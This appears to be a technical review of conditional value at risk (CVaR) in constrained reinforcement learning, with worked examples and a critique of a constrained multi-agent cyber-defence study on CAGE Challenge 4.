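A budget on average cost allows an episode with 100 minutes of downtime if enough quiet episodes offset it. To limit the bad episodes themselves, an operator needs a measure of the tail, the part of the distribution with the highest costs. Two common measures come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that only a stated fraction of episodes exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over that worst fraction.

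### Ten incidents

Suppose a service has had ten incidents. Eight caused no downtime, one caused 20 minutes and one caused 100. The mean is 12 minutes. The CVaR for the worst 20% is the mean of the last two, which is 60 minutes. The VaR at the same level is 0 minutes because 80% of the incidents caused no downtime, and it would still be 0 if the worst incident had lasted a week.

Let C be the cost and α the fraction of outcomes that counts as the worst. (Some papers state the complement, so the worst 10% may appear as 0.1 or as 0.9.) The VaR is the smallest z for which Pr(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate CVaR without finding the VaR first:

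CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }

Here ν is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average excess above it. For the ten incidents and α = 0.2, the formula gives these values.

| Threshold ν | Average excess | ν + excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (20 + 100) / 10 = 12 | 60 |
| 10 | (10 + 90) / 10 = 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 / 10 = 8 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 / 10 = 5 | 75 |

The minimum is 60, as expected. Every threshold from 0 to 20 reaches it, and the VaR is the lowest of them.

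Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that costs vary continuously. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) is one of several papers that also define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above the VaR, which is equivalent for continuous costs. But here the VaR is 0, so that definition averages every incident and gives 12 minutes instead of 60. Ties at zero are common when the cost is downtime or a count of reimages. The minimisation formula handles them correctly, and also works when the chosen fraction includes only part of an incident. For example, the worst 15% consists of the 100-minute incident and half of the 20-minute one, with a mean of 73.3 minutes.

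### What a CVaR limit permits

CVaR is never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits how often losses exceed that limit. For example, a 99.9% uptime target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the worst 10% of months must average no more than 43.2 minutes, then at most 10% of months can exceed 43.2 minutes.

However, a CVaR limit bounds the average over bad cases and does not cap the worst one. A service could run perfectly in 999 months out of 1,000 and be down for 4,320 minutes, or three days, in the remaining one. Its worst 100 months would average 43.2 minutes of downtime, which meets the limit exactly. In general, under a limit B, a loss with probability p below α can be as large as αB/p.

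A smaller fraction makes the limit stricter. In this example, the worst 1% of months average 432 minutes of outage, which exceeds the limit. But a single outage of 432 minutes in 1,000 months would still pass this stricter test. An organisation that can never accept a three-day outage also needs a cap on each episode.

### An objective, a limit or a report

Researchers use CVaR in three ways. Some train the agent to maximise the mean return of its worst episodes. Others keep the usual objective and limit the CVaR of a separate measure of harm, such as downtime. A third group ignores the tail during training and reports CVaR afterwards.

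A policy can do well on the tail of the return and badly on the tail of downtime. In the table, a hard attack occurs in one in ten episodes, and the return is the negative of the damage from attacks.

| Policy | Damage: nine episodes / hard attack | Downtime: nine episodes / hard attack | Mean return, worst 10% | CVaR of downtime, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimage on any suspicion | 10 / 10 | 80 / 80 minutes | −10 | 80 minutes |
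| Wait for stronger evidence | 5 / 40 | 10 / 40 minutes | −40 | 40 minutes |

An agent that maximises its worst returns prefers the first policy, which breaks a 50-minute limit on the CVaR of downtime in every episode. Subtracting 0.1 points from the return per minute of downtime does not change this preference, since the worst returns become −18 for the first policy and −44 for the second. The episodes with the worst returns may also differ from those with the most downtime. If the agent stops an attack by shutting down half the network, the episode might have a high return and never enter the tail that the agent trains on.

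Bates and colleagues use CVaR only to report results, as the mean number of compromised hosts in the worst 5% of episodes. In Yawning Titan, averaged over all network sizes and move orders, five reward schemes rank in the same order by CVaR as by the overall mean. In MiniCAGE, the three schemes with the best means rank in reverse order by CVaR. These figures count compromised hosts, so they do not measure the tail of the downtime distribution. Bates and colleagues leave the use of CVaR as a training constraint for network defence to future work.

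### Learning from the worst episodes

The basic method for using CVaR as an objective is GCVaR, from *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014). It is a policy gradient method, meaning that it estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the objective and then moves the policy in the direction of improvement. Each update works as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
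2. Sort them by return and find the threshold v, the highest return among the worst αN.
3. For each of these episodes, multiply R − v, its return minus the threshold, by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken.
4. Add the results, divide by αN and change the policy accordingly.

With 100 episodes and α = 10%, the update uses ten episodes. If the threshold is −30, an episode with a return of −100 has a factor of −70, so its actions become much less likely. An episode with a return of −31 has a factor of −1 and has little effect on the update.

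Subtracting the threshold is necessary because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the worst 10%. Tamar and colleagues proved that without this subtraction, applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes does not give the correct gradient, even with unlimited data. GCVaR's estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The method converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

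None of the factors is positive, so the agent learns what to avoid from its failures but learns nothing directly from its successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this blindness to success. In the paper's maze, a short path leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average, while a longer path avoids the guard. The short path has the better mean return, but the long path has the better return in the worst 5% of episodes. During GCVaR's training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes ranked among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer it.

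Learning can stop when many bad episodes have the same return. Suppose an untrained defender loses its key server in a quarter of its episodes and each of these episodes gets the same minimum score. At α = 5%, every episode in the tail then has a return equal to the threshold, so all the factors are zero and the policy does not change. Greenberg and colleagues proved an upper bound on the chance of escaping such a plateau. With these percentages and 400 episodes per update, the bound is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. GCVaR's theory assumes continuous returns, which rules out such ties.

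Their remedy, CeSoR, changes both the episodes the agent experiences and the share it learns from. The agent learns from all episodes at first, and the share then falls gradually to the target, such as the worst 5%, after 80% of the training. A sampler identifies the conditions behind the worst episodes and generates them more often, with weights to correct for the change. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent improves.

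In the maze, the agent needed both the gradual schedule and the sampler. With only the schedule, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn the long one. In another test, an agent rented servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. GCVaR kept eight servers running at all times. An agent trained on the mean normally kept four and responded slowly during surges. CeSoR kept five and added more when a surge came, which gave better worst-case returns than GCVaR with a smaller reduction in mean return.

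CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions. A designer can make fast attackers appear more often in a network simulator, but not on a live network, where nobody can schedule the attacks.

### Charging for downtime in the tail

To limit the tail of a cost, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, combine the minimisation formula with a Lagrange multiplier λ. In the notation used for budgets, the training objective becomes

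E[G] − λ × (ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α − B)

For fixed ν and λ, this is a penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above ν. If α = 0.2 and ν = 20 minutes, the 100-minute incident has a penalty of 5λ × 80 = 400λ, and the other nine have none. A budget on the mean would penalise each minute equally in every incident.

Training adjusts all three unknowns. It updates the policy to improve the penalised return. It raises the threshold ν if more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν, and lowers it if fewer do. It updates the multiplier as it would under a budget on the mean cost, but uses the estimated CVaR instead of the mean.

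Chow and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. They tested the algorithms on personalised advertising and on a problem of when to accept a price. Linear programming solves small problems with a budget on the mean, but Kushwaha and colleagues point out that it generally does not work with CVaR constraints, which do not fit its linear structure. For example, a policy that reimages ten machines per episode and one that reimages 100 in every tenth episode can take each action equally often overall but have different tails.

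A penalty that depends on the whole episode gives the agent little information about which action caused an outage. Many recent methods therefore train a distributional critic, which predicts the distribution of future costs for each action instead of only the mean. Suppose the critic predicts that waiting will produce the same distribution of downtime as the ten incidents, and that removing a process will cause 15 minutes of downtime every time. Waiting has the lower mean, at 12 minutes, but its worst 20% of outcomes average 60 minutes, so a penalty on the tail would favour removal.

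Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an early method, assumes that costs follow a bell curve. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is 1.40 for the worst 20% and 1.755 for the worst 10%. The ten incidents have a standard deviation of 29.9 minutes, so the estimates are 54 and 64 minutes, while the true values are 60 and 100. The error is largest for the rarest outages. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the assumption can fail when the cost distribution has a heavy tail or several peaks. It instead uses a critic that predicts quantiles, a set of points along the distribution, and averages the highest quantiles to get CVaR without assuming a shape.

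### Plans that change halfway

A distributional critic estimates the distribution of costs from the current state onwards, whereas a limit on monthly downtime covers the whole month, so the two can lead to different actions. Suppose 95% of months are quiet. In the other 5%, an intruder reaches the payroll database, and the agent can either reimage it, which takes 50 minutes, or remove the malicious process. Removal causes no downtime half the time and a 90-minute outage otherwise.

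| Response | CVaR over all months, worst 10% | CVaR once the intruder has arrived, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reimage | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Remove the process | 22.5 minutes | 90 minutes |

At the start of the month, the plan with the better CVaR is to remove the process if an intruder arrives. Once an intruder has arrived, reimaging has the better CVaR. CVaR over a whole episode is therefore not time-consistent, because a time-consistent measure rules out such reversals. This causes difficulties for standard reinforcement learning, which works backwards from later decisions and would choose reimaging.

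Fixing the threshold ν solves the problem because the agent then minimises an ordinary average, the expected cost above ν. In the example, the best threshold is zero, since most months have no downtime. Removal has an expected downtime of 45 minutes and reimaging 50 minutes, so the agent prefers removal both before and after the intruder arrives.

With a higher threshold, the best action can also depend on how much downtime has already occurred, even if the network is in the same condition. If ν is 40 minutes, a 15-minute reimage adds nothing to the excess when the service has been down for 10 minutes, but adds 10 minutes when it has been down for 35. Chow and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state, much as some budget methods add the remaining budget. This makes exact solutions harder to compute because the state then contains a continuous quantity.

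Another option is to apply CVaR anew at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only such repeated measures are time-consistent. But repeated CVaR differs from the CVaR of the total loss and can be far more cautious. If a service has a 10% chance of a 60-minute outage on each of two independent days, the worst 10% of two-day periods average 66 minutes of outage. Applying CVaR to each day in turn gives 120 minutes, as if both outages always occurred together. An operator who used this figure with a 70-minute limit would reject the policy, even though its two-day CVaR is within the limit.

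### A decomposition that overstates the result

A separate 2015 paper by Chow and other co-authors avoided tracking the accumulated cost by replacing it with a risk level between 0 and 1, which the agent updates during the episode. Many researchers later adopted this approach, believing that it finds the best policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail to do so however fine the grid is.

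Their counterexample has a single decision and concerns the worst half of the outcomes. The agent starts in situation A or B with equal probability. In situation A, it can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. In situation B, it always receives 10.

If the agent plays safe in A, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses of 50, which make up 20% of all outcomes, and some of the 10s, which fill the other 30%. The CVaR is

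(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

The best possible value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

For a fixed policy, CVaR equals the value under the least favourable division of the worst half between the two situations. The error arises because the decomposition optimises the action separately after each division is set. The resulting choice is to gamble when situation A receives more than 60% of the weight and play safe otherwise, but a real agent has to settle on one action. For a network operator, this kind of error would mean forecasting less downtime in the tail than any policy can achieve.

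The decomposition still correctly evaluates a fixed policy, so it can be used for reporting. Hau and colleagues also confirm that methods that track accumulated reward or cost are unaffected, including the constraint method with the threshold ν. A similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR, but VaR does not reflect the size of outages that exceed it.

### Results on simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tail costs of standard algorithms on simulated robots with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On three navigation tasks with hazards, five algorithms that limit the mean cost averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget in their worst 10% of episodes.

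Most of these agents exceeded the budget on average as well as in the tail. Of nine combinations of algorithm and task, only Constrained Policy Optimization on the easiest task had a mean within the budget, at 19. Its worst 10% averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the best agents' reward.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. The methods included a remaining budget in the state, a multiplier that responds to the tail, and a critic that predicts quantiles of cost. As the constraints tightened, reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of costs stayed above about 130.

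They also tested their own method, OQ-SAC, adapted from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its three cost critics each predict 16 quantiles, and the penalty uses the average of the highest four. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those that might combine high reward with low cost. A quarter of each training batch for the critics comes from the 10% of recorded steps with the highest cost. They fix the penalty weight by hand for each task.

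The table gives the mean cost of the worst 10% of 100 test episodes, averaged over training runs. The first four tasks involve running below a speed limit and the last four involve navigation. The two comparison methods use a Lagrange multiplier to limit the mean cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 | 581 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 97 | 18 |
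| Ant | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 358 | 475 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 397 | 245 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | 468 | 331 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | 204 | 76 | 396 |

OQ-SAC met the limit in every run on three running tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. No method met it on any navigation task. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, within the budget, but the worst 10% of its costs averaged 204.

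The tail penalty does not explain the successes, because a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost also met the CVaR limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A standard Lagrangian method with a lower budget for the mean cost also met the limit on some running tasks, in tests with one run each.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had high reward. Tetteh and Fleming present this link as a pattern across eight tasks, not a proven cause. At least one method met the limit in every run on each of the four running tasks, but no method did so on any of the four navigation tasks, so some other difference between running and navigation might explain the results.

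If the same pattern holds for networks, the first question is whether a defender can stop typical attacks with little downtime. If stopping an attacker nearly always takes 80 reimages, a CVaR limit of 50 reimages leaves only policies that defend poorly.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains several critics on different random parts of the data and penalises actions for which their cost predictions disagree. It uses neither distributional critics nor estimates from the worst episodes. On one pushing task, no comparison method had a higher return or a lower CVaR. But the critics disagree mainly where data are scarce. If they have all been trained on enough outages to agree on the average cost, the penalty is small even when the rare outages are severe.

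### Rare outages in small samples

An estimate of CVaR for the worst 10% of 100 episodes averages only ten of them. For the service with a three-day outage in one month out of 1,000, the true CVaR of the worst 10% is 43.2 minutes. A test of 100 months has a 90% chance of containing no outage, in which case the estimate is zero. If one outage occurs, the ten worst months average 432 minutes, ten times the true value. A test of 1,000 months still has a 37% chance of containing no outage, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 months.

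For small samples, the estimate is also too low on average, because the minimisation formula fits the threshold ν to the sample. A measured CVaR just below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the policy meets it. A margin of error would help, but the usual methods also rely on the observed episodes, so they cannot account for an outage that never appeared.

Each training update also has few tail episodes to learn from. In a driving test by Greenberg and colleagues, the basic method targeted the worst 1% of episodes, so it learned from only four of the 400 in each update. One of Tetteh and Fleming's multipliers responded to the worst 10% of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses this inefficiency by also using gradients of the VaR.

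In a simulator, the most direct remedy is to generate dangerous conditions more often, as CeSoR does. In the driving test, CeSoR reduced the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. This approach can also improve testing, provided that the evaluator corrects for how often those conditions really occur. That frequency is uncertain for attacks on a company network. If severe attacks are twice as common as assumed, the tail estimate can be half the true value, however many episodes the simulator runs.

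## A test of all three mechanisms in a simulated enterprise network

Silva built a defender for CAGE Challenge 4 that combines a guard on single actions, budgets with Lagrange multipliers and a term based on CVaR. In each episode, the five agents together may order up to 50 reimages, 20 firewall changes and 10 reimages without a visible alert. Silva calls these limits a safety contract. An episode breaks the contract if the agents exceed any limit.

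The study tests two constrained systems. The baseline, C-MAPPO-GAT, has the multipliers and the guard. The full system, ACD³-GAT, adds a memory of earlier observations, the remaining budgets as an input to the policy, a formula that screens proposed actions, and the CVaR term. The baseline stayed within the downtime budget much more reliably than the full system. Neither scored higher than a defender that does nothing.

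### From an alert to an executed action

At each step, an agent receives 210 numbers, nearly all of them 0 or 1. They cover the phase of the mission, messages from the other agents and the state of up to three zones. Each machine has one flag for a suspicious process and another for a suspicious network connection. Suppose both flags are up for the payroll database, no other machine in its zone has an alert, and the team has 12 reimages left. In the full system, the step then runs as follows:

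1. **Observation.** Software turns the zone into a graph with 16 slots for machines, each linked to a node for the zone itself. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, condenses the graph into 64 numbers. A recurrent network adds 32 numbers that summarise earlier steps, as a rough picture of the attacker's behaviour. Further inputs give the remaining budgets and a measure of uncertainty.
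2. **Proposal.** The policy chooses a type of action, here Restore, and then a target, the database.
3. **Screening.** The guard removes every action that would draw on a spent budget. The screen then scores one candidate for each remaining type of action. If the proposed type ranks first, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise, the screen substitutes the type that does.
4. **Execution.** The actions of all five agents go to the simulator together.
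5. **Accounting.** The reimage adds 1 to the downtime cost. It adds nothing to the count of unjustified reimages, because an alert was visible. If two other agents also order reimages, the team starts the next step with nine left.

The screen uses a small model of how an intrusion spreads. Each raised flag adds 0.5 to a machine's risk, so the database starts at 1. A Restore multiplies that risk by 0.05, a Remove by 0.3 and a decoy by 0.7. The risk then spreads along the links for two steps with a strength of 0.3, which a firewall block reduces to 0.03. The final score is a weighted average in which a server counts twice as much as a user machine. With the published coefficients and no initial risk on the zone's own node, the example gives these scores.

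| Candidate | Risk score for the zone |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.176 |
| Deploy a decoy | 0.123 |
| Block the zone | 0.090 |
| Remove the process | 0.053 |
| Restore the database | 0.009 |

The screen adds the current multiplier for each unit of cost and a small penalty for using up a budget, then picks the action with the lowest total. Restore ranks first while the downtime multiplier is below about 0.04. Above that, Remove ranks above it because Remove has no cost under the contract. Silva's text defines an unjustified Remove as a false positive, but the formula includes only Restores, so stopping a wrongly flagged program adds no cost.

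Silva set the coefficients by hand and says they need recalibrating before use on another network. The coefficients matter a great deal because the executed action always has the type that this formula ranks first, while the learned policy mainly influences the target. The formula also omits the effect on users. Blocking the zone roughly halves the risk score, and the only penalty for cutting off the staff is that of one firewall change.

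### The guard and the multipliers

The guard acts at every step, while the multipliers change only after each batch of episodes. In the full system a batch has eight episodes, so a run of 200 episodes updates the multipliers 25 times. They follow the usual update rule, with a step size of 0.01.

The guard blocks costly actions only once the budget has reached zero, and it updates the budget only after all five agents have acted. After 49 reimages, each agent sees one left, and all five may order it, bringing the total to 54. If the guard worked as described, that would be the maximum for any episode, and every breach of the downtime budget would be an overshoot of one to four reimages. A guard that blocked all reimages once fewer than five remained would prevent these overshoots.

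A more troublesome side effect of the firewall budget is that any zone blocked when the budget runs out stays blocked until the episode ends. Lifting a block counts as a firewall change, so the guard forbids that too. The defenders then keep losing points because of the effect on the zone's users.

The guard also limits how much a batch can raise the multipliers. An unguarded batch that averaged 355 reimages would raise the downtime multiplier by 3.05, as in the earlier example. With the total capped at 54, one batch can raise the multiplier by at most 0.04. That increase still brings the screen in the example close to the point where it ranks Remove higher, but it gives the policy's own training only a weak signal.

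### Results

The table gives the main results. IPPO trains the five agents independently with PPO. MAPPO trains them with a shared critic that sees all five observations. MLP stands for a plain neural network and GAT for the graph attention network. In the MAPPO versions, only the critic uses the graph network, and the critic is not used after training.

| Method | Episodes (runs) | Mean return | Mean return, worst 10% | Reimages ordered | Over the downtime budget |
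|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 (3) | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Random valid actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple alert rules | 140 (3) | −8,124 | −10,456 | 115.9 | 100% |
| IPPO | 600 (3) | −4,254 | −6,299 | 314.4 | 100% |
| MAPPO-MLP | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316.2 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| CVaR-MAPPO | 100 (1) | −5,131 | −6,509 | 429.6 | 100% |
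| Constrained baseline | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Full system | 600 (3) | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

All eight unconstrained learners, including four not shown here, exceeded the downtime budget in every episode. They ordered between 311 and 430 reimages on average, six to nine times the limit. The constrained baseline exceeded the budget in two of 600 episodes. The full system averaged 48.2 reimages, so close to the budget that it must have used most or all of its reimages in most episodes.

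The last column gives violation rates for only the downtime budget. For the other two budgets, firewall and false-positive costs, Silva charts only the averages. The baseline's rate of breaking the contract, which covers all three budgets, could therefore be higher than 0.3%.

The reimage column counts orders, whether or not they run, because the cost depends on the name of the action an agent sends. The simulator drops an order to a busy agent, and none of the challenge's own wrappers prevents such orders. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that makes the KEEP defender wait, KEEP ordered 180.9 reimages per episode, of which 102.6 went to busy agents and never ran. Silva describes no such check, so the unconstrained agents may have taken machines down far less often than the table suggests. In the guarded systems, an order that never ran would still use up part of the budget.

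### Training episodes or finished policies

These figures most likely come from training. Each run lasted 200 training episodes, and the table lists 600 episodes for each learner with three runs. Silva's caption calls them evaluated episodes, but Silva does not describe these policies as frozen, meaning that they have stopped learning, as it does for policies in later tests.

If so, the averages include early episodes in which the agents had learned almost nothing, which affects how to read the heavy use of Restore. Silva attributes it to unconstrained learners discovering that reimaging removes intruders and then overusing it. Two results fit a simpler account, in which the learners start out reimaging at random and gradually do less of it. An agent that picks valid actions at random orders 426 reimages per episode, more than all but one of the learners. Frozen IPPO agents ordered 224 in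 a later test, compared with 314 in the table, although that test used other networks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

For the constrained systems, the 0.3% and 13.8% would then be violation rates during learning, when behaviour is normally harder to control than it is with a finished policy. These rates are weak evidence of how well the agents learned to avoid violations, because the guard treats the actions of trained and untrained policies alike.

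### Comparison with doing nothing

A defender that sleeps for all 500 steps scores −6,792 and never reimages anything. It does better on both score and reimaging than the constrained baseline, which scores −6,992.

The baseline scored about 200 points below no defence. Rice and colleagues found that doing nothing scored −6,593 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,340 between episodes. If the baseline's scores vary about as much, the gap is 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The results therefore do not show that the baseline is worse than no defence, but they provide no evidence that it is better. The full system scored 1,352 points below no defence, a gap of more than ten standard errors, so its interventions did net harm.

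The one-point penalty for each Restore cannot account for this, since 48 reimages lose only 48 points. Firewall blocks are a more plausible cause. The simple alert rules, which block a zone whenever network alerts persist, score almost the same as the full system, and the guard can leave zones blocked for the rest of an episode. This is still a guess, because there is no breakdown of the score by cause. Rice and colleagues report that the simulator's function for producing one fails with an error.

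Silva argues that the loss of return is acceptable and even necessary, because an organisation could not deploy a policy that exceeds its downtime budget in every episode. This is a good reason to reject the unconstrained learners but not to accept the constrained ones, since an organisation can get full compliance by switching the agent off. In the introduction, Silva also requires the agent to contain the intrusion for an episode to be acceptable, but the formal definition of the contract includes only the three budgets.

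The study's measure of catastrophe does not fill this gap. It counts episodes in which the mean alert level exceeds 8. The constrained baseline has no such episodes, but neither does a policy of doing nothing. Random actions score much better than doing nothing, yet 10.7% of their episodes count as catastrophes. The measure evidently tracks how many alerts the defenders see more than how much damage the attacker does.

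### Published scores on the same challenge

All the scores in the table are very low for this challenge. The best results in the competition, which Silva cites from Kiely and colleagues, were −113 for a hand-written defender and −193 for a learned one. These come from a different evaluation setup that did not record costs, and Silva uses them only to show the scale of the rewards. The scale appears to be the same in both setups, because two independent measurements of the score for doing nothing differ by only 3%.

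The learned defender that scored −193 is KEEP. King, Bowman and Huang's *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes it as the best entry that did not rely on heuristics and puts it fifth overall. KEEP's policy treats actions as functions of the machines and links in a graph, which lets it handle the new network the challenge generates for each episode. The best learner in Silva's table loses about twenty times as many points as KEEP.

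Much of the difference probably comes from the length of training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch four times, and it averaged −2,211 after 500 episodes and −458 after 2,000. Silva's agents trained for only 200 episodes, or 300 in the longer runs. The comparison between constrained and unconstrained learning therefore covers only agents early in training, and it does not show whether the loss in defensive performance would shrink with more training.

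The published defenders' results also weaken the broader claim that learning from rewards alone leads to excessive reimaging. In Rice and colleagues' tests, KEEP ordered 77.5 reimages per episode and scored −187. H-MARL Expert, another learned defender with published code, ordered 37.2 and scored −136. Neither has a budget, yet H-MARL Expert's average is below Silva's limit of 50. The average does not show how many episodes exceeded that limit, and the counts do not include firewall changes. Still, a well-trained agent can evidently defend this network with about a tenth of the reimages that Silva's unconstrained learners ordered. One reason may be the simulator's one-point penalty for each Restore, which discourages needless ones once an agent's other losses are small.

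### A tail term with the wrong sign

The full system's CVaR term targets the worst returns, not the worst downtime. After each batch of eight episodes, the training program selects the worst tenth by return, rounded down but with a minimum of one episode. It therefore always selects one episode, or 12.5% of the batch.

PPO learns from advantages, estimates of how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic expected. The full system combines several of them:

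A = A(reward) − Σ λₖ A(costₖ) − 0.1 A(CVaR) − 0.05 A(attacker) − 0.01 A(override)

A(CVaR) equals A(reward) for the worst episode and zero for the other seven. In the worst episode, the reward part is therefore

A(reward) − 0.1 A(reward) = 0.9 A(reward)

A term meant to emphasise the worst episode appears to reduce its weight from 1 to 0.9. The code may use the opposite sign, which would raise the weight to 1.1. Either way, the change is small and affects one episode in eight.

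The attacker term also seems to have no effect. It is meant to reflect how far an adaptive attacker can lower the defenders' score, but it has the same value for every step in a batch. The program subtracts the batch average from all the advantages before using them, which cancels any constant. The override term, which discourages proposals that the screen has to replace, varies between steps, so the subtraction does not cancel it.

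CVaR-MAPPO tests tail weighting without budgets or a guard. It multiplies the advantages of all but the worst episodes by zero, so it learns nothing from the others, which is the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues described. It also does not subtract the threshold, a step that Tamar and colleagues proved necessary for a correct gradient.

Silva compares CVaR-MAPPO's return of −5,131 with MAPPO-MLP's −3,937 and concludes that reweighting the tail is less effective than explicit cost constraints. But CVaR-MAPPO had one run of 100 episodes and MAPPO-MLP one run of 200. If the returns are averaged over training, early episodes, when the agents are still unskilled, count for more in the shorter run. MAPPO with a different graph network, also run once for 100 episodes, scored −4,387, so CVaR-MAPPO looks weaker even at equal length, though single runs are not enough to confirm this.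 More importantly, CVaR-MAPPO's objective did not include downtime, so its 429.6 reimages per episode are not evidence about a CVaR limit on downtime, which Silva did not test.

### Longer runs, new networks and an adaptive attacker

Two further runs of 300 episodes for each of three methods gave nearly the same results.

| Method | Mean return | Reimages ordered | Over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
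| MAPPO-GAT | −4,033 | 357.1 | 100% |
| Constrained baseline | −6,962 | 10.1 | 0.7% |
| Full system | −8,132 | 48.8 | 14.3% |

The methods rank in the same order, but 50% more training improved neither the returns nor the violation rates. If these figures are also training averages, the agents learned very little between episodes 200 and 300.

Silva next tested the policies on network layouts not used in training. The constrained baseline stayed within the downtime budget in all 120 episodes and ordered 14.9 reimages on average. IPPO and MAPPO-GAT exceeded the budget every time. This is the study's best evidence that the baseline's low reimage count comes from the trained policy and guard together, rather than from the particular networks used in training. The baseline's return was −7,286, again no better than doing nothing.

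The full system was not included in this test because the part of its policy that selects a target depends on the network layout. This is a serious restriction because the standard version of the challenge draws a new layout for every episode. The extra components therefore have no results on unfamiliar networks.

In the last stress test, an attacker learned with PPO for 20 updates against one frozen defender policy of each kind. The table shows how the defenders' return changed from its value at the first update.

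| Frozen policy | Largest drop | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | −1,147 | −835 |
| Constrained baseline | −476 | −8 |
| Full system | −541 | +680 |

Silva interprets the smaller drops as a sign of greater robustness, but a policy that already scores about as badly as no defence has less room to fall. If each policy started near its average in the main results, MAPPO-GAT at its worst would have scored about −5,100, still far better than either constrained system at the start. The full system's gain of 680 points suggests that the attacker did not learn to exploit it, or that the scores were noisy. Silva reports only returns for this test, so it is unclear whether the defenders stayed within the downtime budget while the attacker adapted. An attacker could, for instance, deliberately trigger alerts until the defenders have no reimages left.

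### A learned shield that looks ahead

The guard checks only the current step. Silva also tried a temporal shield, a recurrent network that takes the last eight steps and a candidate action as input and predicts whether the episode will exceed each budget within the next 100 steps. The shield rejects a proposed action if the predicted risk of exceeding the downtime budget is above 5%, or if the action would push any of the three totals over its limit. It then picks a substitute, preferring actions that fit all the budgets.

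The network learned from 40,000 sequences drawn from 180 recorded episodes. On sequences held back for testing, it distinguished future downtime violations almost perfectly. At the 5% threshold, it accepted about a third of the candidates, and only 0.11% of those led to a violation. The task is easier than it sounds because the inputs include the costs so far. Once an episode has exceeded a budget, the correct prediction for every later step is a violation, and the inputs already show that the budget has been exceeded. For an agent that orders 355 reimages per episode, most steps come after that point.

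A better test is whether the shield improves decisions. Silva added it to one frozen copy of the full system and ran 100 episodes.

| Measure | Full system | With the temporal shield |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −8,144 | −7,331 |
| Reimages ordered | 48.2 | 39.3 |
| Over the downtime budget | 13.8% | 5.0% |

Return and downtime both improved, but the shield may not account for all of the improvement, because the first column averages three whole training runs and the second describes one finished policy. However, the shielded system averaged 105.2 firewall changes per episode against a budget of 20, and exceeded that budget in 31% of episodes.

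The published rule should have prevented this. Waiting is always available and uses none of the firewall budget, so the shield can always find a substitute that fits. Even with five agents acting at once, the total could not exceed 24 changes. Yet the average was 105.2, so the 31 episodes that went over budget must have averaged at least 295 changes each. A separate limit of 20 for each agent would not explain this either, because it would cap the total at 100. The code must differ from the published rule. Silva calls the firewall budget the shield's active weakness and does not claim that the shielded system is better overall, but does not explain the excess.

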